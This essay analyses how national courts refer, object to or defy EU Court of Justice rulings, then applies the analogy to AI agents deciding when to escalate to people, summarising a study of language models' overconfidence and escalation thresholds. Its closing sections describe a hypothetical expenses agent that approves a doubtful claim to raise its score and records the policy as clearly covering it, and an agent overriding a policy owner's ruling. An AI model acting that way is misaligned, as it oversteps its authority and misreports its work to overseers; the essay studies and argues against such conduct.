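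The Court of Justice developed its case law on rights over the following years, and in 1977 the Community's political institutions jointly promised to respect them. In *Solange II* (1986), the German court said it would not exercise its review as long as the Community's protection of rights remained comparable to Germany's.

The Court of Justice had already recognised fundamental rights in 1969, so *Solange I* cannot have started this development. In *Nold*, decided two weeks before *Solange I*, the Court also began to draw on human rights treaties. The German case was already pending, so the Luxembourg judges may have been responding to a threat they could see coming. The threat probably sped up a change that had begun partly for other reasons.

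The German court's first reference to Luxembourg, in January 2014, concerned Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), a plan the ECB announced in 2012 to buy the bonds of euro states in financial trouble. The German judges thought the plan probably exceeded the ECB's mandate, but suggested limits that might make it lawful. In *Gauweiler* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld the plan, relying on safeguards against financing governments. For example, the ECB could not announce its purchases in advance and had to wait some time after a government issued a bond before buying it. The German court accepted the answer in 2016 despite serious objections.

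The concession was modest, because the ECB's draft rules already included a waiting period. But *Gauweiler* turned such safeguards into legal conditions, and the German court could later check the PSPP purchases against them.

*Taricco*, the Italian dispute about time limits for prosecuting tax fraud, is the clearest case of a court changing its answer. Italian law allowed interruptions to extend those limits by only a quarter, and complicated cases often ran out of time. The 2015 ruling, which answered questions from a criminal court in Cuneo, required Italian courts to disapply that cap if it prevented effective punishment in a significant number of serious cases.

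In many countries such time limits are procedural, so a court can lengthen them for offences already committed. In Italy they belong to substantive criminal law, which must be precise and not apply retroactively to a defendant's disadvantage. The Italian Constitutional Court explained this in 2017, when it made the second reference in the dispute, and warned that it might block the *Taricco* rule if the Court of Justice did not accept the point. The Court of Justice then accepted that Italian judges need not disapply the cap if doing so would violate either requirement. In 2018 the Constitutional Court held that the rule was too vague for any Italian court to apply.

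The national courts did not refuse a binding answer in any of these three disputes. Each explained what troubled it and left the Court of Justice a way to meet the objection. Defenders of refusal can reply that the Court of Justice listened only because refusal might follow, and that nobody would fear a threat that no court ever carried out. That is a fair point, and these cases cannot settle it because every objection came with a threat of refusal.

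### If every court may refuse

A power to refuse looks more harmful when all 27 member states have it. Suppose each country's highest court rejected one ruling in a hundred, independently of the others. A given ruling would then have a 0.99²⁷, or about 76%, chance of applying throughout the Union, so nearly a quarter of rulings would be rejected by at least one court. The real share would be lower if the courts mostly rejected the same unpopular rulings, but uniformity matters most for those rulings. In Article 344 TFEU, the member states promised not to settle disputes about the treaties by methods other than those the treaties provide, and each relied on the others to keep that promise.

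The possibility of refusal can also lead the Court of Justice to change its ruling. In the earlier line example, the national court was at 0.3, the Court of Justice was at 1, and the national court would lose 0.6 by defying a ruling. The national court will comply with any ruling less than 0.6 away from its own position, so the Court of Justice can avoid defiance by moving to just below 0.9. If the national court cared little about its reputation and would lose only 0.2 by defying the ruling, the Court of Justice would have to move to just below 0.5. If the Court of Justice gives way to threats as such, it will make the largest concessions to the courts that would lose the least by defying it, however weak their arguments are.

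If a court may refuse a binding answer, a government that controls its constitutional court can have it declare an unwelcome ruling *ultra vires*, and then say that it is only obeying its own judges.

### The Polish rulings of 2021

Critics of *PSPP* often cite Poland as proof of this danger. From 2015 the Law and Justice party reorganised the Polish judiciary, and the Court of Justice objected to several of the changes. In April 2020 it ordered Poland to suspend the power of the Supreme Court's new Disciplinary Chamber to try cases against judges. In March 2021 it ruled that Polish courts might have to disregard legislation that stopped them from reviewing how the judicial council proposed candidates for the Supreme Court.

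Poland's Constitutional Tribunal rejected both decisions. The Disciplinary Chamber asked the Tribunal whether the order against it was constitutional. On 14 July 2021, in case P 7/20, the Tribunal held that the Court of Justice had acted *ultra vires* because Poland had not conferred power over the organisation of its courts on the EU. Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki brought the second case, K 3/21. On 7 October 2021 the Tribunal declared parts of the EU treaties unconstitutional, including Article 19 TEU to the extent that it let Polish courts review judicial appointments.

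Dean Spielmann, the advocate general in the case that the European Commission later brought, explained in *Opinion of Advocate General Spielmann delivered on 11 March 2025* (Spielmann, 2025) that the Tribunal ordered every Polish public body, including the courts, not to apply the rules it had rejected. The Tribunal also denied effect to future interim orders about the Polish judiciary. Spielmann called the October ruling an "unprecedented revolt".

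The evidence that the Tribunal relied on *PSPP* is mixed. The Tribunal used the same basic ideas as the German court. In P 7/20 it accepted that interim orders could bind Polish courts, but only if they stayed within the Union's conferred powers and respected Poland's constitutional identity, subsidiarity and proportionality. Morawiecki had praised the German judgment in May 2020 as one of the most important in the Union's history.

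But the operative parts of the two rulings rest on the Polish constitution and do not mention the German court. The Tribunal had insisted on the supremacy of that constitution as early as 2005, when it reviewed Poland's accession treaty. *La fine delle “Corti ribelli”?* (Silvestre, 2026), a study of the dispute, also cites rulings from March and April 2020 in which the Tribunal barred ordinary judges from questioning judicial appointments. The Tribunal had therefore taken its position before the German court decided *PSPP* that May, and the German judgment helped mainly by making that position look respectable.

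The comparison also omits that the German court first referred a question to Luxembourg. Poland's Ombudsman urged the Tribunal to do the same, according to Rule of Law's *Legal Polexit*, but it did not. The Danish and German courts had each rejected an answer in a single dispute and did not challenge the treaties themselves. *Statement of retired judges of the Constitutional Tribunal of 10 October 2021* (Biernat, Dębowska-Romanowska and colleagues, 2021) denies that any other constitutional court had issued a similar judgment.

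In November 2021, in case K 6/21, the Tribunal extended the argument to the European Court of Human Rights, rejecting that court's finding that the Tribunal was subject to the right to a fair trial. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2021) warned that Polish authorities could now choose which of the human rights court's judgments to treat as binding.

### Commission v Poland

The Commission took Poland to the Court of Justice in 2023 over the two rulings about EU law and over the Tribunal's composition. The Court upheld the whole action on 18 December 2025, in case C-448/23. Its press release, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), summarises the main findings.

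On ultra vires review, the Court held that national courts cannot decide the limits of the EU's powers for themselves, because doing so involves interpreting EU law, which only the EU courts can do definitively. A national court that doubts whether the EU had power to act, or doubts an interpretation by the Court of Justice, must raise the doubt in a preliminary reference.

The Court held that Poland could not use its constitutional identity to escape the values in Article 2 TEU, which include the rule of law and judicial independence. Poland had freely accepted those values when it joined. Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* highlights the judgment's broader statement that the duty to respect national identity gives member states no power to depart unilaterally from EU law. That leaves identity some role within EU law. Spielmann gives the example of national rules protecting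 an official language, which may justify restricting free movement.

The Court also found that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. In December 2015 the lower house of parliament had elected three judges to seats that its predecessor had already filled. A year later the Tribunal chose candidates for its presidency in a rushed meeting, where eight of the 14 judges present refused to vote. Julia Przyłębska, who became president, received five votes, including those of the three disputed judges.

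The judgment does not really answer the worry about a body that defines its own limits. The Court of Justice reasoned that it must decide where EU power ends because this is a question of EU law, but the dispute is about whether the Court alone should decide such questions. An opponent in Brussels Signal's *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025) complained that the Court had given itself a power found in no treaty. The Court's better argument rests on what would happen if 27 national courts each drew the line separately.

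The Court also ruled on national ultra vires review without hearing anyone defend it. A new Polish government withdrew the country's defence in January 2024 and accepted all the complaints, and Belgium and the Netherlands intervened on the Commission's side. The Court still had to decide whether Poland had broken EU law.

Scholars have mostly welcomed the result but disagreed about the reasoning. Jakub Jaraczewski and Laurent Pech, in Verfassungsblog's *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law* (2026), think the Court should have begun with the Tribunal's independence. In their view, if the Tribunal was no longer a court, it could not issue proper judgments, and a long discussion of national courts' duties was unnecessary. They suspect that about two thirds of the judgment was implicitly aimed at genuine constitutional courts, above all the German one. If so, the order of the Court's reasoning makes more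 sense than they allow, because a ruling only on the Tribunal's composition would have given the German court no guidance on *PSPP*.

The part on primacy may matter little in Poland. Wojciech Sadurski, in *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), calls it academic because the government has accepted the breach and nobody takes the Tribunal seriously any more. Rebuilding the Tribunal will be harder because President Karol Nawrocki, an ally of Law and Justice, can veto legislation. Wahl notes in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* (2026) that the Commission could eventually ask for a fine.

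Wahl takes the judgment to settle, for other countries, that courts must resolve such conflicts through references and not by unilateral decisions. Neither he nor Jaraczewski and Pech report that any constitutional court has given up ultra vires review in response. The German doctrine remains in place, and the judgment will not be properly tested until an independent court next receives an answer it considers indefensible.

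Governments may meanwhile rely more on national identity than on the EU's limited powers. In *Between Values and Identity*, a study of EU case law, Petkova (2026) finds that since 2017 member states have increasingly invoked national identity to justify possible breaches of the Union's basic values, and not only to protect constitutional, cultural or linguistic diversity.

### Objecting, refusing and evading

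Debates about "judicial resistance" often run together three acts that have very different effects:

| Act | Example | Can the Court of Justice respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting and asking again | The second *Taricco* reference | Yes, before the national court decides |
| Refusing openly with reasons | *Ajos* and *PSPP* | Only after the national court has decided |
| Evading quietly | Calling a disputed point clear or irrelevant | Usually not, because it never learns of the case |

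An objection leaves the authority of the answer intact. The national court gives the Court of Justice information it lacked, as the Italian judges did about their criminal law, and *Commission v Poland* expressly allows this even when the objection is to the Court's own case law. Objecting makes the parties wait longer, and a court that repeats the same question without new reasons is only delaying the case.

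Open refusal breaks EU law, but everyone can see the breach and test the reasons for it. The case for allowing it would be strongest if an independent court had referred the matter twice and stated its real objection, and the Court of Justice had still ignored a clear limit in the treaties. Neither *Ajos* nor *PSPP* meets that standard, because neither court referred its final objection before acting on it. The Polish rulings fall much further short, because the Tribunal made no reference and was not independent.

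Quiet evasion is the hardest to defend, because the arguments about limited powers and better answers both depend on someone hearing the objection. A court that conceals its disagreement by invoking acte clair doesn't check anyone's power or help improve an answer.

Punishing only open refusal could make quiet evasion more attractive. In the earlier example, a court at 0.3 that lost 0.4 by failing to refer would refer only if its chance r of persuading the Court of Justice was above one third. If a stronger sanction raises the loss from defiance from 0.6 to more than 0.7, the court will comply with an unwelcome ruling instead and lose 0.7. Its expected loss from referring becomes (1 − r) × 0.7, so it will refer only if r is above about 43%. A court with a 40% chance, which would have referred under the weaker sanction, will no longer do so.

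### Which arguments carry over to an AI agent

Suppose the policy owner tells an AI agent that the supplier's conference ticket counts as a forbidden gift, but the agent is confident that it is ordinary business hospitality. Most of the arguments for refusing a binding answer would not justify booking the ticket anyway.

The argument from limited powers depends on a constitutional mandate. A national court can say that its constitution made it a guardian of powers which the people never gave to the EU. The company gave the agent its authority and made the policy owner responsible for the gift policy. If the policy owner starts ruling on another field, such as holiday pay, the agent has good reason to doubt the answer. But it should take that doubt to whoever assigned the responsibilities, because nobody asked the agent to police them. The argument from constitutional identity is even weaker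 for an agent, which has no constitution or electorate of its own to protect.

The argument that resistance improves answers applies in part to AI agents. A policy owner can overlook an earlier decision or misunderstand the facts, and an agent that points this out may get a better ruling. This justifies a reasoned objection and perhaps a second request, but not a threat to act regardless, because the agent has no independent standing to bargain over company policy.

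An agent may still have to decline some instructions. If the policy owner told it to record a bribe as hospitality, it could stop and report the problem to someone with authority over the policy owner. It could do this without claiming any power to interpret the gift policy, and people in the company would still decide what happened next. If it booked the conference ticket against the policy owner's answer, it would take that decision away from them.

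## Courts that refer for leverage, delay or cover

A reference has side effects that a judge may want more than the answer. The ruling binds other courts, including those above the judge who asked, and governments find it hard to ignore. The case also pauses for more than a year, and another court takes responsibility for the result.

### Getting around a superior court

In 2009 a Catholic hospital in Düsseldorf dismissed a senior doctor because he had remarried after a divorce. It did not hold department heads of other faiths to the same rule. The Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, ruled for the doctor. The hospital then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which can overturn other courts' judgments if they violate the constitution.

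The German constitution guarantees religious communities the right to run their own affairs. Under long-standing case law, judges mostly let the churches decide which jobs were tied to their ethos. The Constitutional Court applied that case law in October 2014 and ruled for the hospital.

When the case came back, the Federal Labour Court referred it to Luxembourg. In *IR v JQ* (2018), the Court of Justice held that national courts must check for themselves whether a church's demands on its staff are proportionate and "genuine, legitimate and justified" in light of its ethos. The Federal Labour Court then ruled for the doctor again. According to Spieker, it briefly considered whether the Luxembourg ruling exceeded the EU's powers or touched Germany's constitutional identity, but did not send the question back to the Constitutional Court.

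The Federal Labour Court had meanwhile referred a similar case to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg. *Holy Orders or Higher Law* (Siebold, 2025) recounts that in 2012 Vera Egenberger applied for a job with a Protestant welfare organisation that required church membership, which she did not have. She did not get an interview and claimed compensation for discrimination. After the Luxembourg court ruled in April 2018, the Federal Labour Court awarded her about 3,900 euros, and the employer complained to the Constitutional Court.

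In both cases, the Federal Labour Court, like the lower court at 0.7 in the earlier line example, was closer to Luxembourg than to the court that could overturn it.

The Constitutional Court held on 29 September 2025 that the Luxembourg ruling in *Egenberger* was not *ultra vires* and kept its primacy (FCJP, 2025). But it found that the order to pay compensation violated the employer's right of self-determination, so it set aside the Federal Labour Court's judgment and sent the case back. The Bundestag's *Der Egenberger-Beschluss des BVerfG vom 29. September 2025* (2025) explains that, under the new balancing rule, the more a post matters to the community's religious identity, the more weight a membership requirement carries against the protection from discrimination.

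The Federal Labour Court therefore had its judgment overturned but still changed the law. Religious employers in Germany had been able to require religious membership for almost any job, and Verfassungsblog's *Winning by Losing* (2025) credits the Luxembourg court's intervention with ending this practice. The timing supports that view, since the Constitutional Court upheld its old approach in 2014, before the two Luxembourg rulings, and adjusted it after them. However, *Religiously Sensitive Union Law in Fundamental-Rights Pluralism* (2026), also on Verfassungsblog, stresses that the Constitutional Court did not abandon its established case law.

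The Federal Labour Court's reference in the doctor's case was probably not overuse. As a court of last instance, the Federal Labour Court had a duty to ask, because the Court of Justice had not yet said how closely judges should examine a church's requirements under the directive. That duty applied even if the Federal Labour Court also hoped to escape a precedent it disliked. Spieker presents the case as a bypass of the Constitutional Court, and worries that such references weaken constitutional courts at a time when many are under political pressure.

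It has since obtained another ruling, in a case about a Catholic pregnancy advice service that dismissed a counsellor for leaving the Church. Agence Europe's *A Catholic association cannot dismiss an employee solely because she has left* reports that the Court of Justice held on 17 March 2026 that the service could not dismiss her solely for that reason. The service employed people outside the Church for the same work, and the counsellor had not openly acted against the Church.

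### Do references empower lower courts?

Legal scholars have long used cases like these to explain why lower courts refer questions when they don't have to. Krommendijk (2019), in *Why do lower courts refer in the absence of a legal obligation*, describes two versions of this explanation. In Joseph Weiler's version, a reference is a "sword" against the legislature. Many countries let only their highest courts strike down a statute, but EU law allows any judge to set aside a statute that conflicts with it, and a ruling from the EU Court of Justice makes that safer. In Karen Alter's version, lower courts use references to "leapfrog" the courts above them, as the Federal Labour Court did with the Constitutional Court.

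Krommendijk's comparison of Ireland and the Netherlands, based on court decisions and 45 interviews, suggests that lower courts usually decide whether to refer for practical reasons rather than to escape their superiors. Lower courts make most of the Irish references, but around two thirds of the Dutch ones come from the highest courts. Irish judges mostly explained that if a question had to go to Luxembourg, it was better to send it early. Most Dutch judges thought that the highest courts had more time and expertise.

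Krommendijk also interviewed British judges for a later book, *National Courts and Preliminary References to the Court of Justice* (2021). Judges in Ireland and the United Kingdom firmly rejected both versions of the theory. One Irish judge said, "I do not need cover or a fig leaf."

Such denials are easy to make, but the judgments support them. Krommendijk found no British or Irish case in which a lower court had used a reference to bypass the supreme court, but he found quite a few in which a court declined to refer because a higher court had already declined to. Tommaso Pavone, a political scientist who studied Italian, French and German courts, likewise found judges who were overworked, unfamiliar with EU law and reluctant to refer. In his account, much of the initiative came from lawyers, who looked for suitable cases and sometimes drafted the questions.

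Some Dutch judges, however, openly described the motives that Weiler and Alter had proposed. A chamber of the Amsterdam District Court handles European arrest warrants, under which one member state surrenders a suspect to another. Dutch law allowed surrender only if the offence carried a sentence of at least 12 months in the Netherlands. The chamber was fairly sure that this condition breached EU law, but it referred the question because the legislature could not ignore a ruling from the Court of Justice. The Court confirmed the chamber's view in only 23 days. A judge and a legal secretary of the chamber also said that the purpose of all its references was to stop the Dutch Supreme Court from quashing its decisions.

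Krommendijk thinks leapfrogging, or referring a case to bypass a higher national court, at least partly explains four of the five migration law references that Dutch lower courts made from 2013 to 2016. These judges distrusted the Council of State, the highest court in their field. One of them said of a reference, "The Council has been consciously passed over."

Leapfrogging can also fail. In *YS*, an asylum seeker's access to the immigration service's internal minutes depended on the meaning of "personal data", and a judge in Middelburg challenged the Council of State's narrow reading of the term. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in those minutes was not personal data, which largely supported the narrow reading.

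This evidence counts against empowerment as a general account of why judges refer. It is weaker evidence against the claim that empowerment helped to build EU law, because a few references can have large effects. The rulings that established primacy and state liability both began as references from lower courts. Empowerment could explain such landmark cases even if most judges who refer simply want help with a difficult provision.

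### Judges who question their own independence

Some judges have used references to put pressure on the executive. In the German states, the justice ministry appoints, appraises and promotes judges, and controls the courts' resources. Spieker describes how, after the Court of Justice ruled against changes to the Polish judiciary, several German judges asked it whether they were independent themselves.

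Only an independent court may make a preliminary reference, so if the Court of Justice had shared the judges' doubts about the independence of German courts, it would have had to declare the reference inadmissible. This could still have been a victory for the judges, since a finding that German courts lacked independence would have put great pressure on the ministries.

The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden tried this in a data protection case, *Land Hessen* (2020). The Court of Justice found the court independent enough and answered its data protection question. A regional court in Erfurt set out the concerns in more detail in a dispute over diesel cars, but that case was removed from the register without a ruling.

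Polish judges had more urgent reasons to refer questions. In 2018, a judge in Łódź and another in Warsaw asked the Court of Justice about new disciplinary rules that they feared the government could use to punish judges for their decisions. In *Miasto Łowicz* (2020), the Court declared both references inadmissible because the judges didn't need an answer about disciplinary rules to decide their cases, a town's claim for public money and a kidnapping trial. But it added that a state may not discipline judges for making a reference, when the authorities had already begun inquiries into both of them.

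The Court has rejected other Polish references because of who made them. In December 2023, in case C-718/21, it held that a panel of the Supreme Court's Chamber of Extraordinary Control was not an independent tribunal because of how its members had been appointed. The panel had asked about rules on judges who wanted to stay in office past retirement age, not about its own independence.

Judges on the government's side can also use references as leverage. In *Getin Noble Bank* (2022), a Polish Supreme Court judge who got his post through the disputed appointment system used a reference to question the independence of judges appointed under earlier systems, including the communist one. The Court of Justice presumed that he was entitled to make the reference, because no final judgment had found otherwise. It held that those earlier appointments did not by themselves cast doubt on the judges'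 independence.

The two judges in *Miasto Łowicz* clearly wanted more than help with the cases before them. Their references fit the definition of strategic overuse, although many people would sympathise with the judges, who had few other ways to protect themselves. The Court of Justice could refuse their questions as unnecessary without deciding whether their fears were justified.

### Disputes arranged to obtain a ruling

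Sometimes the parties invent the need for an answer. In *Foglia v Novello*, an Italian wine dealer, Pasquale Foglia, sold liqueur wine to Mariella Novello and had it delivered to France. Under their contract, she did not have to pay any tax that France or Italy charged in breach of European law. A similar clause protected Foglia in his contract with the carrier. The carrier paid a French tax on the wine and billed Foglia, who paid without relying on that clause. He then sued Novello for the money in a local court in Piedmont.

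Both parties argued that the French tax was unlawful. The Italian judge asked the Court of Justice whether they were right, and in March 1980 the Court refused to answer because there was no real dispute. When the judge asked again, the Court explained in December 1981 that its task was to help national courts decide real cases, not to give advisory opinions on general or hypothetical questions. It also wanted to take special care when private parties in one country used a lawsuit to attack the laws of another.

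It was mainly the parties who acted strategically here, and the judge may have believed he had to decide a real claim. The signs that the dispute was contrived were unusually clear, since Foglia had paid a bill he could have refused and then agreed with his opponent about the law.

A less obvious case is *Mangold* (2005), one of the Court's most disputed rulings, which established the age discrimination principle at issue in *Ajos*. A Munich lawyer had hired a 56-year-old man on a fixed-term contract, which German law made easier for older workers. The employee sued over the time limit, but his employer had publicly argued that the law was invalid, and the German government suggested that the dispute was contrived. The Court of Justice answered the labour court's questions anyway, reasoning that the labour court needed the interpretation to decide the claim and that a dispute can be real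 even if both sides agree on the law.

That approach avoids punishing honest test cases, in which someone creates a situation to challenge a law that really affects them. But it also gives parties who want a ruling an obvious way to improve on *Foglia*, by making sure the contract has real consequences and the court needs the ruling to apply it.

### Delay and the Texas abortion law

In the United States, a federal court can ask a state's highest court what state law means, a procedure called certification. The case waits for the answer, and the delay helps whichever party benefits from the existing situation. Critics accused the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Texas, of using certification to delay a dispute over Senate Bill 8.

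This 2021 Texas law banned abortions after cardiac activity could be detected, at about six weeks. Private people enforced it by suing anyone who performed or assisted a banned abortion, and could win at least $10,000. The law barred state officials from enforcing it directly, which made it hard for clinics to find anyone to sue. In December 2021 the US Supreme Court dismissed most of the clinics' challenge, but eight of the nine justices let the clinics continue suing medical licensing officials, who appeared to have power under Texas law to discipline people who broke the ban.

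When the case returned to the Fifth Circuit, its judges voted two to one, on 17 January 2022, to ask the Texas Supreme Court whether the licensing officials had this power. The majority reasoned that the clinics could sue the officials only if they did, and that Texas courts have the final word on Texas law. If a federal court guessed wrong, it might restrain officials who had no power to enforce the ban.

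Judge Stephen Higginson dissented because he thought the US Supreme Court had already settled the point for this case and the majority was second-guessing it. The certification had no time limit, and he warned that "justice delayed is justice denied". While the judges waited, the ban stayed in force at a time when the US Supreme Court still recognised a constitutional right to abortion.

The Texas Supreme Court replied on 11 March, after 53 days, that state officials had no authority to enforce the law, directly or indirectly. The Fifth Circuit then ordered the rest of the challenge dismissed.

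That answer supports the majority's decision to certify, because it contradicted the US Supreme Court's provisional reading of the statute and decided the case. The Court's lead opinion had acknowledged that Texas courts had the last word on the statute. The dissent still had a point about timing, because the majority could have sent the case to the trial court, which could have considered temporary relief. But even a victory there would have left private lawsuits possible, so the clinics might have gained little from it. The majority may have welcomed the delay, but the certification is weak evidence of strategic overuse because the judges had a substantial question to ask.

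### Letting another court take the blame

Judges have been more open about referring cases for cover than for delay. Some of the judges Krommendijk interviewed for the 2021 book spoke of an "alibi", or of asking Luxembourg to pull the chestnuts out of the fire.

In *Massar*, the Dutch Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether legal expenses insurance had to cover proceedings in which an employer seeks permission from a public agency to dismiss someone. A positive answer would make insurance more expensive. One judge acknowledged that the Supreme Court already knew the answer and wanted the Court of Justice to "tick the box". Another interviewee thought that if the EU wanted this result, it should announce it, so that "it wasn't us who came up with it".

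The judges in *Massar* apparently feared blame for announcing a correct but unpopular result. The earlier calculation leaves out this motive. It included only the extra blame for being wrong, so an asker who was certain of the answer would never have referred. If u is the private loss a judge suffers by announcing an unpopular result alone, even if it is correct, then a judge who is certain of the answer refers whenever u is greater than the burden of referring. References for cover should therefore include many easy questions with expensive or unpopular answers. *Massar* fits this pattern, since the Court of Justice decided it with three judges and no advocate general's opinion.

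Administrative courts have made similar referrals. Judges of the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal were quite certain they understood the law on awarding a concession for ferries to the Wadden Islands, but wanted the Court of Justice's help because the minister had defended the award so firmly. In a case about a cancelled health insurance policy, a judge admitted that another tribunal had "used" the Court of Justice to express its own view with more authority.

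Krommendijk cautions that the judges mostly offered these accounts after an interviewer had raised the subject, and long after the decision. Another Supreme Court judge denied that *Massar* had been strategic and said that people could reasonably disagree about the answer. Some judges also argued that resistance from a minister or parliament is itself a sign of legal doubt. That goes too far, because a minister can have political reasons to defend a legally hopeless position. But a court may have good reason to be especially careful before setting aside a law that parliament has passed.

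### How common overuse is

References are numerous and slow enough for overuse to matter. Gaudissart, the Court's deputy registrar, reports in *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* that there were 580 new references in 2025, the most in five years, compared with 518 in 2023. Another 65 went to the General Court. The average reference took 16.9 months, down from 17.2 in 2024.

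The total number of references can rise without courts asking more needless questions. Italian courts made 110 of the references in 2025, half of them in February. Gaudissart attributes most of the Italian references to a large number of lawsuits by migrants facing removal, which led many judges to ask what counts as a "safe country of origin". Some of these judges may have wanted support against the government, but a sudden wave of similar cases would produce similar questions even without that motive.

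Researchers can also look for references that failed. Spieker counted orders in German cases from 2009 to 2023 and found that the Court of Justice declared about 0.2% of references inadmissible. It dealt with about 0.8% by simple order, which it can use when the answer is clear from existing case law or leaves no reasonable doubt.

The share for all countries appears to be much higher. Gaudissart reports that orders of these two kinds closed 12% of preliminary ruling cases in 2025. The two figures cover different countries and years, and Spieker's depends on how the Court's search engine classifies orders, so the gap does not prove that German courts draft better questions.

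Neither figure measures strategic overuse, because both count only references that failed in a particular way. The cases in this section illustrate the problem:

| Reference | Apparent aim | Outcome | Would a count of such orders include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IR v JQ* and *Egenberger* | Leverage over the Constitutional Court | Answered by judgment | No |
| Dutch 12-month rule | Leverage over the legislature | Answered by order | Yes |
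| *Miasto Łowicz* | Protection from the executive | Inadmissible by judgment | No |
| *Foglia v Novello* | A ruling on a French tax | Refused by judgment | No |
| *Massar* | Cover | Answered by judgment | No |

A court that wants leverage has good reason to choose a real dispute, ask about a provision that the Court of Justice has not yet interpreted, and explain why it needs the answer. A good, honest reference has the same features. A reference is more likely to fail because the court does not know the case law or forgets to describe the facts than because the court wants leverage.

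Krommendijk, who interviewed judges, found very few references since 2013 in Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom that aimed to challenge the legislature or executive. Most of the examples come from a few Dutch courts, such as the migration courts, where judges distrust the court above them. Spieker, who is more critical of German courts, also calls such uses of referral the exception. Neither can say what percentage of references are strategic, because Spieker looked only at selected landmark cases and the judges Krommendijk interviewed may not have admitted a strategic motive or even recognised it.

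Researchers could find some evidence of a court's motive in the orders by which courts refer their questions. A court that argues at length for one answer and shows little doubt about it may be looking for support for that answer. Researchers would need to interpret this evidence carefully, because the Court of Justice invites national courts to say how they would answer their own questions.

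## AI agents that decide what they should refer

Researchers can have an AI agent decide the same case hundreds of times with one detail changed, which they cannot do with a judge. This should make it easier to find out whether an agent avoids referring a question because it expects an unwelcome answer. So far, researchers have mainly measured how well agents judge their own accuracy and how often they exceed their authority.

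### A taxi home at 21:40

Suppose a company lets an AI agent approve or reject expense claims. An employee who worked late claims 48 euros for a taxi home at 21:40. The travel policy covers taxis only when public transport is "not reasonably available". A bus was running, but the trip would have taken 70 minutes with a change. The policy owner has been strict about travel costs this year and would probably reject the claim if asked. The agent's score rises with each claim it approves the same day, so it approves the taxi and records that the policy clearly covers it.

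The agent has in effect declared an acte clair, and it could have done so for several reasons. It may not have noticed the ambiguity because it never considered whether a slow bus counts as reasonably available. No referral threshold helps in that case, as the Norwegian convictions showed.

The agent may instead have noticed the doubt but overestimated its chance of being right. The policy owner's answer decides which reading of the policy is right, so an agent that expects the owner to refuse should give its own approval a low chance of being correct. If it puts that chance at 85%, it will see no need to ask.

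The agent's description of the question can also bias the result. If it summarizes the claim as "late work, no direct connection" and leaves out the bus, approval will look safe to the agent and, if it asks, to the policy owner. The Danish Supreme Court did something similar in *Ajos* when it included the solution it wanted in its second question.

Finally, the agent may know that the rule is doubtful and that the policy owner would refuse, and choose to act anyway. Only this last case is plainly strategic avoidance, although the prospect of a refusal can also influence the earlier steps. The company sees the same approved claim in every case.

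### Eight models and their thresholds

DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models rate their confidence and choose to act, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher. The researchers could check every prediction against large datasets that record what people decided in each situation.

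Each test had two turns. In the first, the AI model read a scenario and a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The AI model then gave a one-sentence reason and a prediction. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a human. The hint gave the AI model an outside estimate of how likely its prediction was to be correct, so the researchers could see how its escalation rate changed with that estimate.

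DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results and read off the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. A higher threshold means more escalation, although one remark in the paper's introduction mistakenly reverses this. The last column of the table uses the earlier threshold formula to show how bad an error would have to be, relative to an escalation, for each threshold to be the best one.

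| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. Escalation did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model escalated less readily than the smaller one.

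To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and measured how often the model escalated. They then looked for the accuracy stated in the hint at which the same model had escalated equally often. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 pairs of model and condition (66%), where a condition is a group of scenarios that share a feature, such as a high credit score. The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

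A model's average estimate of its own accuracy can be close to correct even when its estimates for individual conditions are far off. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one Wikipedia condition. Confidence also did not predict a model's escalation threshold. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate but escalated more than almost any other model.

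The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% the best threshold. They counted how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

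According to the paper's introduction, stating the costs has no effect by itself. That is roughly true of Qwen3.5-9B but not of GPT-5-mini, which improved by 11 points.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, worked best. DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which they had left out of the training.

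But when they removed the hint, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% across all cost ratios, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as an escalation. The model had assumed an optimistic accuracy, typically 75–85%, and calculated correctly from it. It had learned to apply a threshold without learning to judge its own accuracy. The expenses agent needs to make that judgement, since nobody tells it how likely it is to have read "reasonably available" correctly. Shaikh likewise concludes that the worst failures come from agents that are confidently wrong.

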